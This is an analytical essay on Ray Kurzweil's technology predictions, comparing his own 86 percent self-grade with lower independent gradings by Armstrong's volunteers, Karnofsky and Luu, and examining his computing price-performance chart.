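# Ray Kurzweil's review of his own predictions in The Singularity Is Nearer

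## What Kurzweil predicted, and how the 2024 book reviews it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor, known for the flatbed scanner and an early reading machine for the blind, who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s. Since 1990 he has also published hundreds of forecasts about technology with dates attached. In The Singularity Is Nearer (2024), he writes that events have kept to his schedule. He gave himself a score of 86 percent on one large set of forecasts, but gradings by other people have come out much lower.

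Kurzweil made the forecasts in four books. He wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in the 1980s and published it in 1990. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is the most specific, with chapters on the technology and daily life of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Most of the later argument about his accuracy concerns the predictions for 2009 and 2019. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added graphs and formulas, and its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, followed in 2024.

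Two of Kurzweil's predicted dates are still ahead. He has said since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which it is. Kurzweil has a demanding version in mind, and he treats passing it as the mark of human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across intellectual tasks. He expects the singularity, the point when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times, around 2045. He borrows the word from mathematics and physics as a metaphor, and does not mean that anything becomes infinite.

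### The claim to be on schedule

Kurzweil opens *The Singularity Is Nearer* with his critics, many of whom argued in 2005 that his timeline was too optimistic or that the singularity was impossible. Since then, he writes, progress has sped up "in defiance of the doubters". He lists what has happened: smartphones and social media went from almost nothing to being in constant use, AI mastered *Jeopardy!* and Go, language models such as GPT-4 turned plain instructions into computer code, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by about 99.997 percent. After a chart of computing costs, he concludes, "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity."

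This is a thin review of a forecaster's record. The achievements on the list are real, but Kurzweil does not compare them with his earlier forecasts and their dates, so a reader cannot tell whether AI mastered Go early, late or on time. He comes closest in the first chapter, where he recalls having expected "a great variety of intellectual achievements" from AI by 2020 and cites games, radiology and drug discovery as the fulfilment. That expectation is so broad that it would be hard to get wrong. He also describes how Tomaso Poggio, an MIT scientist, said in October 2014 that machine description of images was at least two decades away, a month before Google showed a system that could do it. This is good evidence that an expert was too pessimistic, but it does little to establish whether Kurzweil was right.

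In the introduction and first chapter, Kurzweil neither counts his hits and misses nor discusses any of his forecasts that failed. The publisher's abstract for *The Singularity Is Nearer* promises an assessment of "many of his predictions", but three reviewers of the book mention no tally. One of the reviews, The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, calls the book a "progress report" on the trend of accelerating technology, which fairly describes the introduction. The reviews are not quite conclusive, because a reviewer could pass over a table in the endnotes.

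In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 one by one. He counted 86 percent as correct, including some he called "essentially correct", meaning that they had not come true by their date but he expected them to within a few years. The 2024 claim rests instead on the chart of computing costs. He told Science Friday in an interview that he had based most of his predictions on that chart, and in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of the new book, he credits the same data with four decades of accurate forecasts.

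### The law of accelerating returns

The chart plots price-performance, the number of computations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, from 1939 to 2023. Kurzweil attributes its rise to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps to build the next, as when engineers use current chips to design better ones.

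Kurzweil set out the argument mathematically in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the earlier book. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW for some constant k, and the solution is an ordinary exponential, W = W₀e^(kt), with a fixed doubling time. He then assumes that the resources going into computing, N, also grow exponentially, and that W grows at a rate proportional to N times V. The solution is now an exponential of an exponential, which he calls doubly exponential growth, and the doubling time keeps shrinking.

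Small changes to these assumptions produce very different growth curves. If dW/dt were proportional to W raised to any power above one, knowledge would become infinite at a finite date, as Kurzweil shows in the same appendix. He sets that case aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. With a power below one, growth would be slower than exponential. Determining which curve computing follows therefore requires data.

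Kurzweil writes in the 2024 book that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the 2005 book appeared. That is roughly 13.5 doublings in the eighteen years to 2023, or one every sixteen months. He states the same rate a few pages later, but it differs from what he had forecast.

On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line and doubly exponential growth curves upward. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), an essay built around an updated version of the chart, makes this distinction and classes Kurzweil's curve as doubly exponential. Kurzweil did the same in 2005, when he wrote that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in mid-century, and every year by the time he was writing. He still described "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential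 growth" in the 2010 essay, but in the introduction to the 2024 book he calls the trend "a roughly straight line".

More than the wording has changed. The 2005 appendix contains a formula for the curve, with S as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Between 2005 and 2023 this formula implies growth by a factor of about 220,000, about twenty times the 11,200 that Kurzweil now reports. He also used it to forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. On Science Friday he put the latest point on the chart at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000, about a seventieth of the forecast, or closer to a fiftieth if the $1,000 is in 2005 dollars.

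A forecast therefore failed on the trend that Kurzweil regards as his firmest. The failure is easy to miss because he has also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review of the new book, he now puts it at 10^14, and on that estimate $1,000 did buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023. The lower estimate may well be better, but the hundredfold cut equals nearly nine years of progress at the sixteen-month rate, and without it the milestone would not have arrived on time. Kurzweil derived the date for the singularity from the same curve. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his 2005 argument as saying that the computing capacity people produce each year in the mid-2040s will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. He has kept the date although the curve has run below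 his forecast.

Kurzweil's earlier curve bent upward too much, and one objection is that he had joined two eras. Machines from before the silicon chip improved along a different, slower path. If a few of them are on the chart, a single smooth curve through all the points must bend upward to get from the slow stretch to the fast one. It keeps bending when extended forward, whether or not chip-making is speeding up. There was also a physical reason for doubt, since by the mid-2000s smaller transistors no longer brought the gains in speed that they once had.

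The historical record supports the objection fairly well. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, a sharp acceleration around the war, and then average growth of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, which is a doubling every nineteen months. Kurzweil writes that a dollar now buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959, which also works out to a doubling every nineteen months. These figures fit a single break followed by steady exponential growth, with perhaps a mild acceleration since 2005, better than they fit a doubling time that keeps shrinking forever. The 2024 chart starts in 1939, so it no longer shows most of the slow period. Kurzweil's caption says the trend goes back at least to the 1880s, but if Nordhaus is right, growth was much slower then.

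Kurzweil has an answer to the physical part of the objection. He argued in 2010 that each technology follows an S-curve, and that when it reaches its limits, pressure on researchers brings in the next, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors. He counts Moore's law, the doubling of components on a chip every two years, as the fifth such technology. Later developments fit this argument. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) traces the frontier from general-purpose processors to graphics chips (GPUs) and then to chips designed for neural networks. But a series of S-curves can also add up to steady or slowing growth, and nothing in it makes the doubling time shrink or determines when the next technology arrives. *Will our children become cyborgs?* notes that the chart is flat from 1978 to 1988 and takes another five or six years to return to trend.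 Predictions for particular years can be badly wrong during such a period even if the long-run trend holds.

Kurzweil's caption also doesn't specify the precision of the calculations the chart counts, meaning the fixed number of bits used to store each number. Computers do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers, and chipmakers have moved towards them because neural networks still work with them. A table in *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, another update of Kurzweil's plot, lists the same Nvidia H100 chip at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit ones. The blog reviewer adds that speeds from before 1970 are estimates from instruction counts, and that the last two points are Google's own AI chips, which customers could only lease, so their prices are notional.

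The chart therefore probably doesn't compare like with like across eighty years. If the 2005 machine handled 32-bit numbers and the 2023 machine 8-bit ones, the shorter numbers account for a factor of about four in the 11,200. Without that factor, the doubling time would be nineteen months instead of sixteen.

Other researchers control for numerical precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by their bit width, and finds that the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 gave 49 percent more performance per constant dollar each year. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, put the doubling time at 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and 2.5 for GPUs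 in general. Doubling every 2.1 years gives a factor of about 380 over eighteen years, far below 11,200. The comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil, because he plots the best machine available, while Epoch AI's newer figure averages over everything that buyers paid for. The move to shorter numbers is also real progress for AI, because the networks still work. Growth is exponential on all these measures, but a doubling time of sixteen months is at the fast end.

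### From cheap computing to products

Even if the curve had been exactly right, it would be only one input to a forecast about products and daily life. Someone also has to write software that makes the computing useful, a firm has to sell it at a price people will pay, regulators may have to approve it, and people have to change their habits. Kurzweil acknowledged part of this in the 2010 essay, where he wrote that nobody can predict which project, company or technical standard will prevail, and that his law covers only information technologies.

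Kurzweil's best forecasts tend to be about things that closely follow the exponential trends he describes. In the 1990 book he expected a computer to defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. In chess, more calculation turns almost directly into better play, and progress doesn't depend on customer demand. Genome sequencing is similar, since its cost fell by 99.997 percent, the kind of decline that his law of accelerating returns describes. Treatments that use the genome are less closely tied to that trend. Sam Kean, reviewing the 2024 book in "We Are the Borg" for *The American Scholar*, objects that there is "no Moore's Law for tomatoes". Crops take time to grow however fast the farmer's data moves, and a drug that looks good in simulation still has to be tested in living bodies. Kurzweil argues that such fields turn into information technologies, and in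 2010 he thought that medicine had just done so. But a forecaster needs to know when a field will make that change, and can't work out the date from the price of computing.

Detail makes predictions even harder to get right and to grade. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds two persistent faults in the 2005 book, trends picked because they fit and "detailed storytelling", and attributes many of the false predictions to the storytelling. A detailed prediction might say that a device will exist, be cheap, be common, replace an older device and work without a cable. If each part independently has an 80 percent chance of coming true, all five come true only 33 percent of the time. If four of the five come true, a grader who scores the prediction as a whole marks it wrong, while a grader who scores each part gives it 80 percent.

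## The 147 predictions for 2009: his own grades and other people's

The 2009 chapter of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many detailed predictions. The 147 that Kurzweil graded in the 2010 essay range from computers and schools to warfare and medicine, and he discusses the evidence for nearly every one. The essay was his second count. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov had listed seven predictions that seemed wrong, and Kurzweil had replied with a summary score for 108. The science journalist John Rennie printed that score in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010).

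| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | Full essay, late 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partly correct | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

The share he counted as correct or essentially correct fell from 102 of 108 (94 percent) to 127 of 147 (86 percent). Kurzweil does not explain the larger total in his overview, but he probably got it by splitting sentences into separate predictions. For example, he had written that a personal computer would translate conversations and also serve as its owner's phone, and he grades the two separately. Splitting alone would probably not have lowered his score, though. The number he graded partly correct grew by 14, so he seems also to have marked some predictions down or added some that he had left out in January. Either way, he was stricter with himself when he went through the chapter line by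 line.

The three misses are probably the same in both counts. Kurzweil had predicted that people would create most text by speaking, which he now thought plausible within another ten years. He had also expected "intelligent roads" to steer cars on long trips, which he said was about ten years off. The third prediction, a joke about Microsoft, was that a company west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line would pass a trillion dollars in market value. Microsoft was worth a quarter of that. Kurzweil noted that PetroChina had briefly reached a trillion and that Beijing is arguably west of the Mississippi, but he counted the prediction as wrong.

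Kurzweil's grades for his dictation predictions are hard to reconcile. In the education section, he marks the claim that most text is created by speaking as wrong. In the computer section, he marks almost the same claim, that dictation software produces most text, as partly correct, although he concedes that it does not. He marks a weaker version, that writers use voice-activated word processing, as correct.

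### Four of the grades

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as rings and earrings. Most readers would take the second part to mean that many people wear clothes and jewelry with computers built in. Kurzweil grades the whole entry correct. His evidence is that people carry phones in their shirt pockets, hang them from belt loops and clip music players to their sleeves, and he describes jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. But a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the shirt. He lists some products that fit the ordinary meaning, including a running shoe with a processor in the sole, but doesn't show that they were common. His best evidence is a market researcher's estimate that about 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009, though he doesn't say which products.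 The entry is correct if "embedded" includes "carried in". Otherwise only the first half is right, and "partly correct" would have been the natural grade.

He also grades as correct his prediction that most portable computers would not have keyboards. In 2009 "portable computer" ordinarily meant a laptop, which had a keyboard. Kurzweil also counts music players, cameras, phones, tablets and game players, which puts devices without keyboards well in the majority. He defends this by noting that the original passage describes devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions. That supports counting phones, but few cameras or music players did those things in 2009. He also uses the term differently elsewhere, citing figures for laptops overtaking desktops to show that people "primarily use portable computers", the first entry on his list. The keyboard prediction fails under that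 narrower meaning, and the laptop figures are irrelevant if the term includes cameras.

In another entry, people "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", joined in a network that Kurzweil calls a body LAN. The plain reading is that people walk about with twelve connected devices. Kurzweil grades the entry essentially correct, using the example of someone sitting at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player and perhaps a wireless headset in their pockets, and a computer and a printer in front of them. He adds that many of these devices contain more than one processor, and that chips with several cores will soon push the number past twelve. His grade therefore depends on counting a printer as being around the body and each core as a computer. Rennie, who was willing to call a music player a computer, still asked how many of these devices were networked at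 all, beyond a phone and its earpiece. The grade also depends on an expectation that the full dozen was a couple of years away. On the plain reading it was not, since a phone, a watch and a pair of wireless earphones are still far short of twelve.

The supercomputer entry involves much less interpretation. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 supercomputers would match the human brain, which he put at 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second. IBM's Roadrunner, his example of a machine already running, managed a little over one. IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine called Sequoia and planned to start it up in 2012, so Kurzweil grades the entry essentially correct. Kurzweil had already said that the prediction was off by a few years, and one critic answered that it was "wildly, laughably wrong". They were measuring the same miss in different ways. When speeds grow this fast,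 a machine that is three years late can be some twenty times too slow on the due date. A three-year error on a ten-year forecast of computing power is respectable, but the prediction was still false in 2009. (On the lower estimate of the brain that Kurzweil has since adopted, Roadrunner was already ten times faster than a brain, but the prediction names the 20 petaflops.)

Much of Kurzweil's evidence also dates from after 2009. He cites the iPad for the keyboard entry and, for other entries, Microsoft's Kinect and a memory module that Samsung announced in December. All three date from 2010. This is reasonable for the entries he calls essentially correct, since they are late by definition. But he says that 115 other predictions were entirely correct by the end of 2009. One of these is that phone calls routinely include high-resolution moving images. He admits that most American mobile carriers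 did not yet offer video calling, and he cites Apple's FaceTime, from June 2010. He has a better case for video calls between computers, which millions of people were already making on Skype, but the original sentence is about telephones.

### Kurzweil's defence and Rennie's criticism

Kurzweil complains that his critics pick out the misses. One commentator listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored almost all the rest. He is right that such a list can't establish a success rate, because anyone who makes well over a hundred predictions will get enough wrong for a critic to write an unflattering article. A critic who wants to dispute the 86 percent has to grade all the predictions in the chapter or a random sample of them.

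He also argues that critics read more into his words than he wrote. He never claimed that all displays would project images onto the eye, only that such displays would exist and that people would use them. Some did exist, and the military had used them for several years, so this prediction should count as correct, though such a weak claim earns little credit. The argument is less convincing for predictions that something would be common. He predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech, but he says in the overview that none were on sale as of June 2009. Apps arrived in the last months of the year, and one topped the iPhone chart in Japan within days of its launch there. Kurzweil says, correctly, that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous, but that does not show that people commonly used these apps.

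The same problem affects his grade for three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers. He predicted that they would be in common use and grades this correct because manufacturers used stacking for most image sensors and some other components. Rennie calls them a niche product and cites a 2008 market survey that expected them to make up about 25 percent of the memory market by 2015 and only about 6 percent of the rest of the chip market. Kurzweil himself quotes a forecast of 6 percent by 2015 for one type.

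More broadly, Rennie objects that Kurzweil reads his predictions literally when that helps and loosely when it doesn't. Kurzweil had asked reviewers to avoid "myopic interpretations" of his words, yet he often defends a prediction by pointing to its exact wording. Rennie's best example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming small enough to be embedded in clothes and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over some of the work of computers, it was already coming true as he spoke, since smartphones dated from the 1990s and the BlackBerry phone from 2002. The prediction could be both true and informative only if it meant something between these two, and Kurzweil did not say what that was.

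Rennie goes too far when he says that most of the predictions border on the unfalsifiable. The supercomputer entry has a number and a date, and so does the prediction that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. Kurzweil showed that a buyer could put together roughly such a machine in 2009 by adding a powerful graphics card. Rennie also wrote before the full essay came out, when he had only the January summary and the replies to Anissimov. Kurzweil objected to the article, and particularly to the word "foolproof", which the magazine later admitted its editors had inserted.

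Kurzweil's last defence is that he made the forecasts by decade, so a prediction for 2009 meant roughly that time and a delay of a few years should not count as failure. He applies the same reasoning to a machine that passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029. He adds that his critics had expected these things decades or centuries later, or never. This has some force as a defence of his general outlook. If the rival view was that translating telephones were fifty years away, he was much closer. But Kurzweil also says that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and for that purpose a few years matter a great deal. Rennie points out that a company that had planned around his dates for automatic driving or speech translation would have been in trouble.

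Kurzweil doesn't always follow his own rule. He predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller, and he grades this essentially correct. But the deployed aircraft he describes, the Raven-B, is an observation drone with a wingspan of four and a half feet, and most of the smaller machines he mentions were still in development.

### Armstrong's volunteers

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter and graded ten of them himself. He drew the ten at random, which addresses Kurzweil's complaint about selection. He gave no credit for near misses in the wording but accepted anything that had happened by the end of 2011. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and could not classify the remaining one.

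Ten predictions and one judge were too few to support a firm conclusion, so Armstrong recruited volunteers through the online forum LessWrong and published the results there as *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions into 172 statements, which nine people rated as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Some rated only part of the list, while Olivia Schaefer rated all of it. Malo Bourgon organised a separate group through Youtopia, a volunteering website.

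| Raters | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 30% | 13% | 57% |

The nine volunteers were mostly confident. Of their answers, 59 percent were a plain true or false, and 29 percent were one of the two weak grades. Because a few people had rated far more statements than others, Armstrong also averaged the scores person by person, but the result hardly changed. He concludes that Kurzweil is "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

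If Kurzweil conceded the whole argument about dates and gave up every entry he calls essentially correct, his score would drop only from 86 to 78 percent, still 36 points above the score from the nine volunteers. The comparison is rough because the two lists divide the chapter differently, but most of the gap must come from entries he calls entirely correct. The important disputes therefore seem to be about the meaning of words such as "embedded", "common" and "portable computer" rather than dates.

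### Problems with the volunteers' scores

The volunteers were not a random sample of informed people, and they knew whose predictions they were judging, so their feelings about Kurzweil may have raised or lowered their ratings. One reader of Armstrong's first test suggested giving some raters a prediction and others its negation, without naming the author. If people tend to agree with whatever they read, which would have helped Kurzweil, the two rates of agreement will add up to more than 100 percent. The 12-point difference between the two groups also shows how much the result depends on who does the rating, so neither figure is precise.

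Kurzweil could also say that the raters didn't know the facts. Many of the products he cites are obscure, and a volunteer who had never heard of a retinal display might mark a true statement as false. A commenter on Armstrong's results proposed showing people Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how much they changed their ratings. This would be a good test, but I doubt it would close the gap, because the facts relevant to entries like the first three above were well known, such as that people carried phones in their pockets.

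Compound predictions are a more serious difficulty, and they can raise or lower the score depending on how a grader divides them. Kurzweil treats the passage on intelligent roads as one entry and marks it wrong. Armstrong's list splits it into two statements, that such roads are in use for long-distance travel and that local roads are still mostly conventional. One volunteer reported marking the first false and the second true. The split turns a miss into half a success, and almost anyone would have predicted the half that came true. Scoring whole paragraphs is much harsher. Another reader graded the same ten paragraphs as Armstrong, required every part of each to be basically right, and put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20 percent. They thought grading sentence by sentence would have given a higher figure.

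Splitting also makes the sample look bigger than it is. Kurzweil has several entries on sound and touch in virtual reality, and several more on whether people buy or rent digital media. Predictions like these tend to succeed or fail together, so the 147 entries amount to far fewer than 147 independent tests.

Armstrong is probably right that even 30 percent would be much better than chance, because a random guess about the technology of 2009 would nearly always have been wrong. Many of Kurzweil's statements were quite specific, such as the one that volunteers' idle computers would form virtual supercomputers over the Internet. But chance is a low standard, and several of his correct entries were safe bets, including that household robots would not yet be fully accepted and that virtual reality would still lack a satisfactory sense of touch. Rennie makes a similar point about Kurzweil's best-known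 success, the forecast in his 1990 book that portable computers would connect people to worldwide networks of information. The French government had been handing out free terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. This makes the forecast less surprising, though Rennie accepts that it doesn't make it wrong.

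It would be fairer to judge Kurzweil against how well other informed people would have done on the same questions in 1999, but Armstrong's gradings don't include that comparison. One reader of those gradings remembered reading the book in high school, when it was new, and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few dozen copies marked like that would show how difficult the predictions looked at the time, which raters in 2013 could only guess.

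## The predictions for 2019, and a longer list

Kurzweil's chapter on 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is bolder than the one on 2009. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) quotes its main claims, which are that computers are "largely invisible", people talk mainly through virtual reality displays in their glasses and contact lenses, and life expectancy has passed one hundred. Other people have graded this chapter, but Kurzweil does not appear to have done so himself. When Fortune (2017) asked whether technology had kept pace with his predictions, he cited his score on the 147 for 2009, and he seems not to have written a similar essay after 2019 had passed.

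### Armstrong's second grading

In 2020 Armstrong split the chapter into 105 statements and again asked for volunteers. Of the 46 who signed up, 34 sent back ratings, and 24 of those rated every statement, which gave him 3,078 judgements on the same five-point scale. This time he dropped the two-year grace period and told raters that a statement had to be true in 2019 and that they should ignore the effects of the pandemic.

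Kurzweil did much worse on the 2019 predictions than on the 2009 list. By one reader's breakdown, about 12 percent of the judgements were "true", 12 percent "weakly true", 10 percent "cannot decide", 15 percent "weakly false" and 50 percent "false". The share judged at least weakly true fell from 42 percent for 2009 to 24 percent for 2019. Some decline was likely, because a twenty-year forecast has more time to go wrong than a ten-year one. But the stricter deadline can't explain most of it, because raters could choose "weakly false" for a statement that had nearly come true, and half of all judgements were "false".

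The raters agreed moderately well. Armstrong measured their disagreement on each statement by the standard deviation, which on this scale would be 0 if everyone gave the same answer, 1.4 if the answers were spread evenly over all five grades, and 2 if half the raters said "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97. The most divisive statement, at 1.7, was that computing is so widespread that a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue. Raters may have disagreed about which students Kurzweil meant.

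All the raters who judged them called five statements false:

- Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye.
- People can be fooled about whether someone is physically present or projected.
- An all-enveloping artificial sense of touch is widely available and fully convincing.
- Such technology is popular for medical examinations and for sex.
- It is often the preferred way to have sex, even when a human partner is nearby.

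These five are close to being a single error, since all of them assume the same leap in virtual reality.

The statement with the best average rating was that a human underclass continues to exist. Armstrong defends it by saying that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but it is still a forecast that an old problem would persist. The second-best-rated statement deserves more credit because it was far from obvious in 1999. Kurzweil wrote that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption, and that privacy would remain a major political issue because databases stored practically every move a person made.

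### Karnofsky's mild verdict and Luu's harsh one

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, drew on both of Armstrong's gradings in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He reports that 52 percent of the ratings for 2019 were flatly false, and that false ratings of both kinds outnumber true ones by almost three to one. He still places Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive but with some notable hits. He argues that a hit rate means little without a sense of how hard the predictions were. He thinks people often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting long-range predictions right while sounding much too sure of them, and he treats the overconfidence as a separate fault.

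Karnofsky's main evidence comes from three science fiction writers. He commissioned Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction, nearly all made thirty or more years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Isaac Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Arthur C. Clarke 47 percent and Robert Heinlein 32 percent. The same calculation on Armstrong's ratings gives Kurzweil 48 percent for 2009 but only about 26 percent for 2019, even with "weakly true" counted as correct. Karnofsky says Heinlein's record "seems really bad", and Kurzweil's 2019 score is lower, though the comparison is loose because the raters and the difficulty of the predictions differ.

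Less than three months later, the software engineer Dan Luu's *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy* (2022) attacked Karnofsky's verdict. Luu first objects to the 12 percent figure because it pools all the judgements, even though some people rated fewer statements than others and, he says, skipped around arbitrarily. He would rather average the ratings for each statement and round to the nearest grade, in which case only 3 of the 105 statements would be rated "true".

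Pooling probably did little harm here. The 24 people who rated everything supplied 2,520 of the 3,078 judgements. Armstrong had also sent out the statements in random order, so anyone who stopped early missed a random selection from the original list. He found that only four people had rated statements out of the order they were given, and that excluding those four did not change the totals.

Averaging has a bias of its own, because it pulls every statement towards the middle of the scale. If 29 raters call a statement true and 5 call it false, the mean is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". The same rule reduces the statements that count as plainly false to 32, or 30 percent. A reader who reanalysed the ratings counted the true statements in four ways:

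| Rule for calling a statement true | Statements out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Mean rating rounds to "true" | 3 |
| Median rating is "true" | 6 |
| Mean rating is better than "weakly true" | 8 |
| "True" is the most common answer | 14 |

The last rule gives 13 percent, close to the pooled figure. Luu also distrusts raters recruited through LessWrong, but nearly half of them gave their names, including Jaime Sevilla, later the director of Epoch AI. Under any of these rules, few of the statements count as clearly true in 2019.

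### How Luu arrived at 7 percent

Luu's score for Kurzweil, 7 percent, comes from a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86 percent claim in an article that linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded an archived copy of that list from the time of the article and found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 (11 percent) including some arguable ones.

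Luu's 7 percent and Kurzweil's 86 percent are scores for different sets of predictions, although they are often compared. About forty of the nearly seventy entries on the Wikipedia list Luu graded are for 2019, and only fifteen are for 2009. Wikipedia's editors also paraphrased the predictions. Luu's score is therefore better compared with Armstrong's second grading, and the gap between those two is small.

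Luu marks an entry right only if every part of it is true as written. He counts near misses as wrong and leaves out entries he finds too vague. One prediction for 2009 is that people use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marks this wrong because only the book-sized ones existed. A prediction for 2019 is that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use, and he marks that wrong too, pointing to the "and". Genetic algorithms, which improve a program by mutation and selection, had not caught on, but neural nets were everywhere by 2019. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued that most people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea.

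Other decisions are harder to defend. Luu calls the prediction that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second technically true, but excludes it because he considers peak speed a silly measure of a computer. That removes one of Kurzweil's clearest successes. Luu can also be lenient, as when he accepts that translating machines were much better in 2019 and in routine use, even though he complains that the prediction is almost meaningless.

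Luu's best argument is that Kurzweil's correct predictions tend to be dull. A low score might be forgivable if every prediction were daring. But one correct prediction was that there would be no global economic collapse. Another was that cochlear implants would be widely used, and their use just kept growing slowly, as it had before 1999. This is a serious point, though Luu's grading rule exaggerates it. Bold predictions usually have several parts, so when every part must be true, mostly short, safe predictions pass. If each part were graded separately, the prediction about neural nets would have counted as a bold success.

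### Right but early

A common defence of Kurzweil is that he foresees the right things and gets the dates wrong. Karnofsky has some sympathy with it, and writes that if AI does make this century the most important in history, Kurzweil will look prescient and only a little early.

The defence needs a time limit, because most of the statements would stay true once they became true. Almost any list of plausible inventions will therefore score better as the years pass. One of Armstrong's readers proposed two testable versions. Most of the 2019 list should be true by 2029 if Kurzweil is consistently ten years early, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. The reader gave the first version a 15 percent chance and the second 25 percent, leaving 60 percent for neither.

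Some of the predictions on the list have come true a few years late. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would be "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities", using them as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* says this wasn't happening, but within a couple of years it was. The Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer* describes a young American who created an AI companion after a break-up during the pandemic and was soon talking to it for 12 hours a day. One user can't show how common such relationships are, but Kurzweil said only that they would be beginning.

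Spoken translation is a similar case. Kurzweil first expected translating telephones to be common by 2009. The commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, writing around 2020, thought that translation apps for ordinary conversation, and glasses that caption speech, had become real only in the previous few years. In 2022, Luu still found the translations "comically bad", though good enough to help a tourist get around. Apple and Google have since built live speech translation into their phones and earphones, but it is less clear whether people use the technology routinely, as Kurzweil predicted.

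The delay can be estimated for computing power. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a $4,000 machine, in 1999 dollars, would perform 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate at the time for a human brain. That budget is about $7,300 in 2023 dollars. At the 135 billion calculations per second per dollar that he reports for 2023, $7,300 bought about a million billion calculations per second, a twentieth of the target. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, as on his chart, the prediction will come true around 2029, which is the ten-year delay that the first version of the defence requires.

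Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 virtual reality displays in glasses and contact lenses would be people's primary way of communicating with each other and using the Web. In 2005 he wrote that glasses would provide full-immersion visual virtual reality by the end of that decade. Companies now sell glasses with small displays, but people still communicate and use the Web almost entirely on phones and ordinary screens, and virtual reality contact lenses are not on the market. Kurzweil also expected chips built from carbon nanotubes to be a prevalent form of circuitry by 2019, but they have not displaced silicon. Neither prediction looks likely to come true by 2029.

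The commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that Kurzweil overestimates changes in hardware and biology but does much better on software. The examples above mostly fit this pattern, although raw computing power is hardware and is only late. The predictions that remain false needed a new kind of physical object that people would wear or that manufacturers would have to learn to make. A companion or a translator could spread to phones that people already owned.

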